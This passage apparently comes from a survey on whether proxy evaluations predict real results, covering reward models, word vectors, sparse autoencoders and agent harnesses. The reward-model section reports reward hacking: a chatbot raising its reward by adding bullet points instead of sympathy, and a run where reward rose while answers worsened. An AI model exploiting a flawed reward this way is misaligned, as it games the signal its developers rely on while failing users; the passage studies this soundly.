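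A reward model's variance affects how fast training raises the score, and its accuracy affects whether the answers also improve. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gain in score, but it was inaccurate and did not lead to the best answers. Accuracy matters more as training continues. In the first experiment, some imperfect reward models raised quality faster than ArmoRM itself during the first two passes, but with longer training their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

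### Similar scores, opposite results

Newer reward models often write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. In *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two such reward models had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks but opposite effects in training.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
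| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choice for a wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Right choice for a wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Right choice for a wrong reason, PPE's human votes | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Lai and colleagues used two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same chatbot, Qwen3-8B, in separate runs with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B improved from an average of 53.9 to 59.1 on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and general conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

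Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasons in the last three rows. In one example, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. The better answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is cold and clinical. A reward model that scores the better answer higher because of its bullet points is still counted as correct. During training, the chatbot can then earn a higher reward by adding bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

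To count such cases, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write or compile reference reasons and check whether each reward model's reasons matched them. They defined a fidelity score as the share of all pairs in which both the choice and the reason were right. The correlation with the average training result was 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity, depending on the benchmark, and 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

These correlations come from only a few reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give better reasons. Much of fidelity's advantage over accuracy seems to come from RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published scores on HelpSteer3 give a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Still, developers most need a warning about reward models like RRM-32B, and only the fidelity score provided one.

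### Accuracy tests designed to predict training

Frick and colleagues used their nine training runs to look for a better test than RewardBench, and produced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It consists of 16,038 pairs of answers with votes from Chatbot Arena users, and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that software can check for correctness.

The best single predictor of the chatbots' later Arena scores was simple accuracy on the human votes, with a correlation of 0.77. When Frick and colleagues gave most weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst, the correlation rose to 0.80. They suggest that the weakest area matters because training can exploit it. Measures of how well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots in the data overall had almost no correlation with training results. Training requires a reward model to judge individual answers, and a model can do this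 poorly even if it is right about which chatbots are better on average.

Frick and colleagues compared many measures on the same nine reward models and reported the best, so the correlation of 0.77 is probably too high. With nine models, the usual approximation gives a range of about 0.2 to 0.95 for the true correlation. The training results also came from votes on the same website as the test data, so the test may look better than it would for a chatbot with different users.

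The second part of PPE can reveal over-optimisation directly. Frick and colleagues let each reward model choose from 1 answer, then 2, and so on up to 32, and plotted how often its choice was correct. With a good reward model, the curve keeps rising, because a larger set is more likely to contain a correct answer. On programming tasks, the curves of many reward models eventually fell, because a larger set is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. These curves predicted the Arena results less well than accuracy did, but Frick and colleagues think they may be more useful for methods more prone to over-optimisation than DPO.

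*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair are good by general standards, but only one meets the particular user's needs. The best reward model chose correctly in about 75% of pairs. Ma and colleagues also ranked six reward models by their accuracy on this test and by the quality of a language model's answers when it used them, as judged by another language model that knew each user's needs. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO.

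The evidence does not support Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor. They call it that because its correlation was 0.37, while two earlier personalised tests had correlations of 0.14 or less. With six systems, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and moving one reward model by three places could account for the whole difference between 0.37 and 0.14. The language model they trained was also very small, with 0.5 billion parameters.

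### Predicting the trained chatbot itself

A developer could avoid these problems by training a chatbot with every candidate reward model, but this is expensive. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) predicts the result of such a run from language models already trained with other reward models.

Their method uses the formula from the invented example. Since ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score / λ), comparing a trained model's probabilities with those of the starting model reveals the scores that it learned from. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, then

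new model ∝ starting model × Π (trained model k / starting model)^αₖ

where αₖ is the weight of old reward k and Π means a product over all the trained models. To find the weights, Hamidieh and colleagues have the new reward model score a small sample of answers, then use regression to fit the weights to those scores. They combine the models' probabilities word by word as the text is written, so the developer can read the predicted chatbot's answers without any new training.

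When the new reward combined old rewards from reward models, the prediction reached 78% to 108% of the gain in score from real training. Another test used five language models trained with smaller reward models to predict the result of training with a large reward model of the same family. The prediction matched the gain from real training and was closer to the trained model than a second training run with the large reward model was.

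Predictions for unrelated rewards were less reliable. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore compute a coverage score in advance, which measures how much of the variation in the new scores the existing models can explain. They held out each of 50 rewards in turn and counted a prediction as a failure if it reached less than half of the gain and was no closer to the trained model than the starting model was. Only 3 of the 23 predictions with good coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage. However, coverage cannot be used as a fixed cutoff, because it was near zero for one set of reward models that largely agreed with each other, and the predictions still reached more than half of the gain.

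The main experiments used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and no one has shown that the method works for much larger ones. The gains are also measured by the reward model's own score, which can rise while the answers get worse, as happened with RRM-32B. To notice this, a developer would have to judge the predicted chatbot's answers separately. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether their method predicts such side effects, and they warn that it could miss a rare kind of answer that the new reward model overrates if the sample contains no examples of it. In the hypothetical example, a sample of 100 answers from the untrained chatbot would contain no invented source about 37% of the time.

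## Word vectors and sparse autoencoders: components with no single application

The parsing contests averaged results from three applications, and a parser that did well in one could do badly in another. The problem is worse for components that could serve almost any application. Word vectors and sparse autoencoders both represent something, such as a word or the internal activity of a language model, in a form that other programs or researchers can use. In the formula L ≈ Σ rₖhₖ, each use has its own harms, so the best representation for one use can be a poor choice for another. Nobody can test every use, so researchers rely on proxies, which are easier tests whose results they expect to agree with results in use. Some proxies are intrinsic scores, and others are small tasks that resemble a real use. Researchers often call these tasks "downstream" or "extrinsic" even when no user needs the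 output.

### The word-similarity test

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, usually 50 to 300, that represents a word. Programs such as word2vec learn the numbers from large amounts of text by predicting which words occur near each other, so words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. In the mid-2010s, these vectors were a standard input to programs that label, classify or translate text.

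The most popular intrinsic test compared the vectors with people's sense of which words are alike, as Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) explain in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*. Raters score pairs of words from 0 to 10. In WordSim-353, a widely used set of 353 pairs, "money" and "cash" score 9.15, while "stock" and "jaguar" score 0.92. The tester then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair's vectors:

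cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in a and b, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The test score is the rank correlation between the pairs' cosines and their human ratings.

Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, checked whether vectors that do well on such tests also do well in use. They trained nine sets of word2vec vectors on 3.8 billion words of English, changing only the window, the number of neighbouring words the program considers on each side. They scored each set on eight similarity tests and then used it as the input to a simple neural network for three labelling tasks. The table shows three of the nine sets.

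| Window | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | Parts of speech | Phrases | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.62 | 0.34 | 96.9 | 91.4 | 85.2 |
| 5 words | 0.67 | 0.31 | 96.7 | 90.5 | 84.8 |
| 30 words | 0.70 | 0.27 | 95.3 | 86.0 | 83.7 |

Larger windows raised most similarity scores but lowered the results on all three tasks. Six of the eight similarity tests had a negative rank correlation with every task (between -0.75 and -0.90 for WordSim-353), so a developer would have done better choosing vectors at random than by their scores on these tests. Another test had weak positive correlations of 0.27 to 0.37. Only SimLex-999 predicted task results well, with correlations of 0.85 to 1.00.

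Chiu and colleagues think the reason is that most similarity tests give high ratings to words that are merely related, such as "rain" and "storm", whereas SimLex-999 gives them only to words with nearly the same meaning. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a window of one word on each side of "discovers" covers "scientist" and "star", which show what kind of word it is. A larger window adds "telescope", which shows the topic. Labelling tasks depend more on the kind of word. To test this explanation, they scored the vectors on two existing subsets of WordSim-353, one of related pairs and one of similar pairs. Going from the smallest window to the largest raised the score by 0.11 on related pairs and by 0.03 on similar pairs. This only partly supports the explanation, because the score rose on similar pairs too.

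Faruqui and colleagues listed further problems with similarity tests. Most tests assume that a word has one meaning, so "bank" and "money" score 8.5, and vectors that reflect river banks get lower scores. Words that are about equally common have more similar vectors than their meanings justify. The tests have no separate data for tuning, so developers who adjust their vectors to raise a score fit them to the test. The right notion of similarity also depends on the use. For example, a part-of-speech tagger can treat "cat" and "man" as similar because both are nouns. Faruqui and colleagues advised developers to compare vectors on their intended task and to accept that the ranking will change from task to task.

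### Intrinsic scores that track some tasks

Chiu and colleagues' nine sets of vectors differed only in window size, so any test that favours large windows would have correlated strongly and negatively with the tasks, whatever else it measured. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) object in *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* that developers seldom choose between vectors that differ only in this way.

Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016), in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, compared 21 sets of vectors from several different methods. They also designed an intrinsic score, QVEC-CCA, that uses text in which people have marked the meaning of each word, rather than ratings of word pairs. Each word gets a profile of how often it has each meaning in the text. For example, "fish" means an animal 68% of the time and food 16% of the time. The score is the highest correlation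 that any weighted combination of the vectors' numbers can reach with any weighted combination of the profiles' entries. For grammatical tasks, the profiles list parts of speech instead of meanings. The table gives the Pearson correlations between three intrinsic scores and the results on five tasks.

| Intrinsic score | Topic | Metaphor | Sentiment | Parts of speech | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
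| WordSim-353 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.46 | -0.38 | 0.68 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.20 | -0.21 |
| QVEC-CCA | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

QVEC-CCA scores correlated well with performance on the three tasks that depend on meaning. Their correlation with part-of-speech tagging was only 0.23, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 21 sets of vectors, even though the profiles for that task consisted of parts of speech. SimLex-999 also lost its advantage, as its correlation with part-of-speech tagging was 0.98 when only the window varied but 0.20 when the whole method did. An intrinsic score that predicts performance in one pool of components may therefore fail to do so in another, even on the same task.

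Wang and colleagues, who trained six kinds of word vectors on the same text, also concluded that results on some intrinsic tests match performance in applications more closely than others. Two versions of the same test can give very different results. In outlier detection, where the program has to find the word that does not belong in a group, GloVe, a popular kind of vector, came first of the six on one set of groups and last on another.

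The tasks in these studies were themselves proxies. Few people want part-of-speech tags for their own sake, and Sparck Jones had used grammatical analysis as an example of something ordinary users never see. A good tagging result shows that the vectors help a tagger, but it would take a separate test to show that a better tagger helps anyone.

### Bias in the vectors and bias in applications

Word vectors also pick up stereotypes from the text they come from. The usual measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each job title, the tester takes its average cosine similarity to male words and subtracts its average similarity to female words. In an invented example, "physician" has an average similarity of 0.50 to male words and 0.40 to female words, a difference of 0.10. "Secretary" has averages of 0.35 and 0.50, a difference of -0.15, so the gap between the two jobs is 0.25.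 The full score compares two lists of jobs. It is the gap between their average differences, divided by the standard deviation of the differences across both lists.

Many researchers tried to make applications fairer by lowering this score, assuming that less biased vectors make the software that uses them less biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no study that had checked this assumption. They made vectors more or less biased, then trained two kinds of program on each version, one that works out who a pronoun refers to and one that detects hate speech. They measured the first program's bias by comparing its accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one with a male physician, with its accuracy on sentences that do not. They compared the hate speech detector's performance on tweets aimed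 at different groups.

No correlation held across all the conditions. For pronouns, they found a moderate positive correlation with word2vec vectors but none with fastText, which builds word vectors from fragments of words. For English hate speech, bias in the vectors correlated negatively with the gap in recall when they changed the bias through the training text, and positively when they changed it in the finished vectors. They advised developers to measure bias in the application itself.

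Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two measurements had covered different biases, because the vector test had used words for careers, family and school subjects, while the pronoun test concerned jobs such as doctor and secretary. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors, taking the vector test's word lists from the application tests. Matching the lists raised the rank correlation between bias in the vectors and bias in the pronoun program from between -0.22 and 0.11 to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech, the correlation remained weak even with matched lists, at -0.23 to 0.33, possibly because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the associations of single words matter less.

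The earlier conclusion was therefore right about the word lists that researchers were using, but too broad as a claim about intrinsic bias scores. The high correlations also come from favourable conditions, because Katô and Miyao altered the bias using expanded versions of the lists they then used to measure it. Vectors that differ in other ways might show a weaker link. Even in these conditions, vectors with a WEAT score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun program's F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1). A developer could use the score to rank vectors by the bias they would cause, but not to show that an application was fair.

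### What a sparse autoencoder does

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token it reads. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. Researchers can't tell what the model is representing by reading the list directly, because each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that splits the list into features that people can try to interpret. Its encoder turns the 2,304 numbers into a much longer list of perhaps 32,768 numbers, called latents, of which only 50 or 100 are active at once. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the active latents. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one concept, such as text in French.

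In the basic design, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

where x is the original list, x̂ the rebuilt one and hᵢ the value of latent i. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in the latents, and the constant λ determines how strongly. Allowing more active latents generally lowers the reconstruction error, so developers compare designs at the same level of sparsity.

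Testers also measure reconstruction by putting the rebuilt numbers back into the language model and checking how well it still predicts the next token. If H is the model's prediction error, then

loss recovered = (H with rebuilt numbers − H with zeros) / (H with original numbers − H with zeros)

Suppose the prediction error is 2.0 with the original numbers, 10.0 with zeros in their place, and 2.4 with the rebuilt numbers. The loss recovered is (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10), or 95%.

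Good reconstruction does not guarantee features that people can understand. With an unlimited number of latents, an autoencoder could give every possible activation vector its own latent and reconstruct it perfectly while explaining nothing. Sparsity can also distort the features. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder can activate fewer latents by learning one for "pig" and another for "mammal except pigs". Researchers call this feature absorption.

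### SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) therefore added tests of what researchers might want to do with the features. They trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including loss recovered, absorption and the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. The table describes the other five.

| Measure | What the testers do |
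|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier on only the few most relevant latents, for example to recognise French text |
| Automated interpretation | Have a language model describe a latent, then have a language model predict from the description which texts activate it |
| RAVEL | Try to change one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there |
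| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier that confuses profession with gender, set the latents most associated with gender to zero, and see how much of the confusion disappears |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Set the latents most important for recognising one profession to zero, and check that the classifiers for other professions still work |

The Matryoshka design trains nested sections of the list of latents, so that the first few thousand, for example, must rebuild the original numbers on their own. It was slightly worse at reconstruction than two simpler designs, but at the usual levels of sparsity it had the best scores on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. It beat the other designs by 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption, and its advantage grew with the number of latents. Choosing by reconstruction alone would have ruled out the design that was best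 at separating concepts on these tests.

Karvonen and colleagues did not find the Matryoshka advantage on SCR with a much smaller language model, perhaps because that model represented professions and similar concepts less clearly. They also found that simpler methods without an autoencoder did better than sparse autoencoders on several of the tasks.

### Checking the benchmark against known features

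SAEBench replaced one proxy with several that look more like real uses, but no one had shown that these tracked autoencoder quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the five measures in the table and sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of 5. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench and the synthetic model used in the audit.

The audit had five criteria for a good measure. It should give higher scores to autoencoders that are truly better. Its scores should rise as an autoencoder trains and stay the same when testers rerun the test with different random choices. It should separate autoencoders by more than its own random variation. It should also rank them the same way when testers change settings that ought not to matter.

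No one knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin checked the first criterion on a synthetic model with 16,384 features, each a known direction in its activation space. Each activation is a sum of a few of these directions, and some features occur only when a broader one is present. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these activations and measured the true quality of each by pairing every learned direction with a true one and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. Checking the other criteria required tests on autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

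| Measure | Variation between reruns | Score as training continues | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.2% | Rises | No separate test |
| Sparse probing | 0.3% to 1.2% | Rises | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.2% | Rises | Not testable |
| Automated interpretation | 0.5% | Rises | Not testable |
| SCR | 3% to 6% | Falls for two of four autoencoders with 10 latents set to zero, and for all four with 50 or more | 0.65 with 10 latents, -0.64 with 500 |
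| TPP | 3% to 39% | Falls with 50 or more latents set to zero | -0.03 with 10 latents, 0.60 with 500 |

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The sign of SCR's correlation with quality also depended on how many latents the tester set to zero. Both tests imitate something a researcher might do, such as removing the influence of gender from a classifier, but that did not make them valid.

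This weakens the evidence for the Matryoshka design but does not overturn it. SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which the design won. However, Karvonen and colleagues set 20 latents to zero in their main comparison, and at that setting SCR still correlated positively with true quality. A 30% margin is also far larger than SCR's variation between reruns. The design won on sparse probing and RAVEL too, and those measures did better in the audit.

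Even the better measures were unreliable for small differences. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the versions that could be reliably distinguished from random variation in training. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and the others were two settings of sae-probes and RAVEL's combined score. The measures' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 with each other across four very different autoencoders, but only 0.08 across the four similar versions. Developers usually compare similar versions, so the winner on a single run of most of these tests would depend largely on chance.

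Reliable measures can also miss serious faults. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained autoencoder, so that its latents no longer matched their directions. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation gave almost the same scores as before, because they use only the encoder, but RAVEL's combined score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A researcher may not need the decoder just to detect concepts, but does need it to change a model's behaviour through its features.

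### Can a synthetic model stand in for a real one?

Every activation in the synthetic model is a sum of a few fixed directions, which is exactly the structure that sparse autoencoders look for. Real language models may not be built this way. Karvonen and colleagues cite research suggesting that some concepts are spread over several latents, and such concepts may have no single direction. Chanin accepts that the audit cannot show that any measure is correct for real language models. A failure on synthetic data is more informative than a success, because a measure that scores a perfect autoencoder below a flawed one has a defect even under ideal conditions.

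The results also depended on the details of the synthetic model. Chanin repeated the test on three variants, in which features occurred more often, occurred less often or varied more in strength. At the standard setting, SCR's correlation with true quality among the trained autoencoders ranged from -0.10 to 0.90 across the variants, but each figure is rough because there were only five trained autoencoders per variant. TPP, which had almost no correlation in the main test, reached 0.65 to 0.77 on all three variants when the pool also included a perfect autoencoder and three deliberately damaged ones. Such extreme cases make a high correlation easier to reach, but the case against TPP is still less certain than the main test suggests.

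Knowing the true features does not settle what counts as quality either. Chanin scored both the match between directions and whether latents are active at the right times, and the two scores often favoured different levels of sparsity. Allowing more active latents usually kept or slightly improved the match between directions, but made the timing worse. Chanin counted a measure as successful if it followed either score.

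The rule that scores should rise during training has a similar weakness. Training improves reconstruction, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that better reconstruction can accompany worse separation of concepts. A falling SCR score might therefore reflect a real loss of separation. The synthetic test is stronger evidence against SCR because it does not assume that scores should rise during training.

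The synthetic test could not include automated interpretation, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model. Automated interpretation is the measure closest to the main purpose of sparse autoencoders, producing features that people can understand, and it therefore remains unchecked against known features. Researchers have also tested autoencoders on neural networks trained to play board games, where the position on the board gives the correct answer. Those networks are real and some of their true features are known, but Karvonen and colleagues note that the measures from that work cannot be applied to language models.

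## Language models in agents: one model, different harnesses

A language model, like a set of word vectors, can serve almost any application, and testers see its quality only through the application they put it in. An agent is an application in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that builds the prompts, runs the tools and determines when the run stops. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming.

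Agent leaderboards usually list each score under a model's name, but the score depends on both the model and the harness. A published "model score" is therefore an end-task score for the whole application.

### From a task to a score

When a tester asks an agent to fix a bug, the harness combines the bug report with general instructions and a list of tools to make the first prompt. It then parses the model's reply to see whether it contains a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to open a file. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. If the tool fails or the reply has the wrong format, the harness may retry, pass the error to the model or end the run. In a long run, it also has to shorten the record of the run, and may cut a detail that the model needs later. The run ends when the model submits an answer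 or the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that each of these steps involves a design decision that can change the score. The model has no memory of earlier calls beyond what the harness puts in the next prompt, so it cannot correct an error that the harness leaves out of that prompt. They therefore expect the harness to matter most in long tasks and when the models are of similar ability.

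A harness can do so much of the task that the model has little effect on the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined ComtradeBench, a test in which agents download trade records from a simulated service that sometimes fails. The original harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring was also faulty because it checked the form of the submission and gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

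When the researchers left these jobs to the model and compared its records with the true ones, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Fixing only the scoring left every model tied. The zeros are hard to interpret because the new version also required the model to write out the whole set of records, which a weak model could fail to do even if it had handled the faulty service well.

### One model on SWE-bench Pro

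SWE-bench Pro tests programming agents on 731 public tasks from real software projects. An agent solves a task if its changes make new tests pass without breaking the old ones. On the test maker's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SWE-agent, a standard harness. A figure of 55.4% for the same model in Claude Code also circulates, and other testers have published scores in between.

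| Harness for Claude Opus 4.5 | Who ran the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Scale, the test's maker | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Augment Code, a rival vendor | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Augment Code | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | Center for AI Safety | 51.4% |
| Auggie | Augment Code, Auggie's maker | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Self-reported | 55.4% |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues compare the first and last rows and attribute the 9.5-point difference to the harness. That is almost twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models on Scale's leaderboard at the time.

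The harness probably doesn't explain all of this difference. Quesma (2026) lists the 55.4% among scores that companies reported for themselves, whereas Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, reports 49.8% for the same model and harness on the same tasks. That is a gap of 5.6 points for Claude Code, while the three harnesses that Joobandi tested with Opus 4.5 differed by only 2 points. Joobandi's employer sells Auggie and had no reason to maximize a competitor's score. But scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex also varied between testers, from 41.0% on Scale's leaderboard to 46.5% in Joobandi's test with the Codex harness and 56.4% in OpenAI's own report, according to Morph (2026), a company that sells coding tools. Differences between testers, such as their machines, settings and time limits, can thus affect scores as much as differences between harnesses.

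Scale's score also has a margin of error of ±3.6 points. The evidence supports a harness effect of between 4 and 10 points for this model, with most results near the lower end. All these figures also depend on the quality of the test, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Newer models score much higher, up to a self-reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the older ones are more useful here because several teams have tested them in different harnesses.

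### Three harnesses and five models on GAIA

Starace (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Five models each attempted 139 questions three times in each of three harnesses.

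The simplest harness, ReAct, is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress, and the same model fills all three roles. The third has the model write a complete plan without tools and then carry it out. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst harness on the harder questions, in percentage points.

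| Model | Gap, all attempts | Gap, without attempts stopped by a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap is 28 points, between 56% for Opus 4.7 with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. This figure excludes attempts that ended early because the software could not process an error message from Anthropic's web-page tool, which happened in about a fifth of Opus's attempts in the two structured harnesses. Counting those attempts as failures is unfair to these harnesses, and it halves the gap to 14 points. Excluding them may be too generous, because the fault occurred when a web page could not be fetched, and questions that depend on such pages may be harder than average. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

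Part of the gap may also come from the tools. ReAct had an interactive browser and no text editor, while the other two harnesses had web search and an editor, so the comparison tests the loop and the tools together. Chance would also produce a gap between the best and worst of three scores even if the harnesses were identical, so GPT-5.5's 6-point gap could be mostly noise.

Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the harness. On the easier questions, with faulty attempts excluded, the gap between harnesses shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap. Developers therefore cannot assume that the harness will stop mattering as models improve.

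### How far harnesses agree about the ranking of models

If a change of harness adds ten points to every model's score, scores from papers that use different harnesses can't be compared, but the ranking of models stays the same. The ranking changes only if some models gain more than others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues measured how often this matters in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), using about 30,000 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models in more than one harness.

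Their measure, published in October 2026, is inter-scaffold reliability. With enough tasks, it comes close to

agreement = V / (V + F)

where V is the variance between models that persists in every harness and F is the variance due to fit, meaning that some models do better in one harness and some in another. The full formula adds terms for the limited number of tasks. Agreement is 1 if all models respond to harnesses in the same way, and 0.5 if fit matters as much as lasting differences between models. It resembles the inter-rater reliability that researchers calculate to check whether two examiners judge the same students alike. It is not a rank correlation, although a low value means that changing the harness is likely to reorder the models.

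The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents rerun the code of scientific papers. At 0.15, fit accounts for more than five times as much variance as lasting differences between models, while at 0.85 the proportions are roughly reversed. The intervals are very wide (0.004 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard) because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses and many combinations were missing. They do not overlap, however, so agreement does differ between these benchmarks.

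A benchmark with a high value can still be unreliable for comparing the best models. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on a corrected, 39-task version of CORE-Bench Hard.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, built for the benchmark | 100% | 51.3% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| The vendor's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 92.3% | 94.9% |

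GPT-5.4 appears very weak in CORE-Agent and excellent in Codex. Reasoning effort can't explain the 44-point difference, because it was the same in both harnesses and higher only in OpenCode. Chance can't explain it either, despite the small number of tasks. The most common failure in CORE-Agent was computing the wrong quantity, while agents in OpenCode more often ran out of time or failed to install the software they needed.

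A wide pool of models raises reliability, just as it raises rank correlations. Hardy and colleagues analysed 34 model settings on the original benchmark, and V is large because the settings range from weak to strong. They advise testers to recalculate reliability when the set of competing models changes.

They also found that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10, because the same fit between model and harness affects every task. On Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete agents (model plus harness) were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. The leaderboards are therefore a good guide to which agent is best on their tasks but, in many cases, a poor guide to which model is best.

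Starace cites a more reassuring 2026 study by Ndzomga, which covered 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. In that study, the harness shifted the scores, but the order of the agents stayed stable.

### One harness for all, the best for each, or a grid

Anyone comparing models has to decide how to handle the harness. In an invented example, one vendor makes Model J and Harness 1, another makes Model K and Harness 2, and a tester runs both models in both harnesses.

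| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Model K | 50% | 64% | 57% |
| Average | 55% | 60% | 57.5% |

Model J scores 10 points higher than Model K in Harness 1 but 8 points lower in Harness 2. When each model runs in its own vendor's harness, Model K leads by 64% to 60%. Averaged over both harnesses, Model J leads by 1 point.

The tester can use the grid to split each score into parts. Model J's 60% in Harness 1 is the overall average of 57.5, plus 0.5 because Model J is slightly better on average, minus 2.5 because Harness 1 is worse on average, plus 4.5 because the two fit together well. The same calculation explains Model K's 4-point win when each model runs in its vendor's own harness. Both models get the same 4.5 points for fit, so the win is 5 points for the better harness minus 1 point for the slightly worse model. It is not evidence that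 Model K is the better model.

A buyer of a finished agent should compare the models in their vendors' harnesses, and a developer who already has a harness should test both models in it. A researcher who wants to know which model is better in general needs the grid. In this example neither is, because the result depends mostly on how well the model and harness fit together.

A common harness is not neutral. Like the parsing contests' common interface, it can favour systems built around its conventions. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, ran several models in one plain harness, Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that OpenAI's models consistently did better in Codex than in Terminus-2, by margins from 4 points for GPT-5.4 to 25 points for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, scored higher in Terminus-2 than in Anthropic's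 own report.

| SWE-bench Pro result | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, Terminus-2 | 56.7% | 50.5% |
| Scale, mini-swe-agent | 51.9% | 59.1% |
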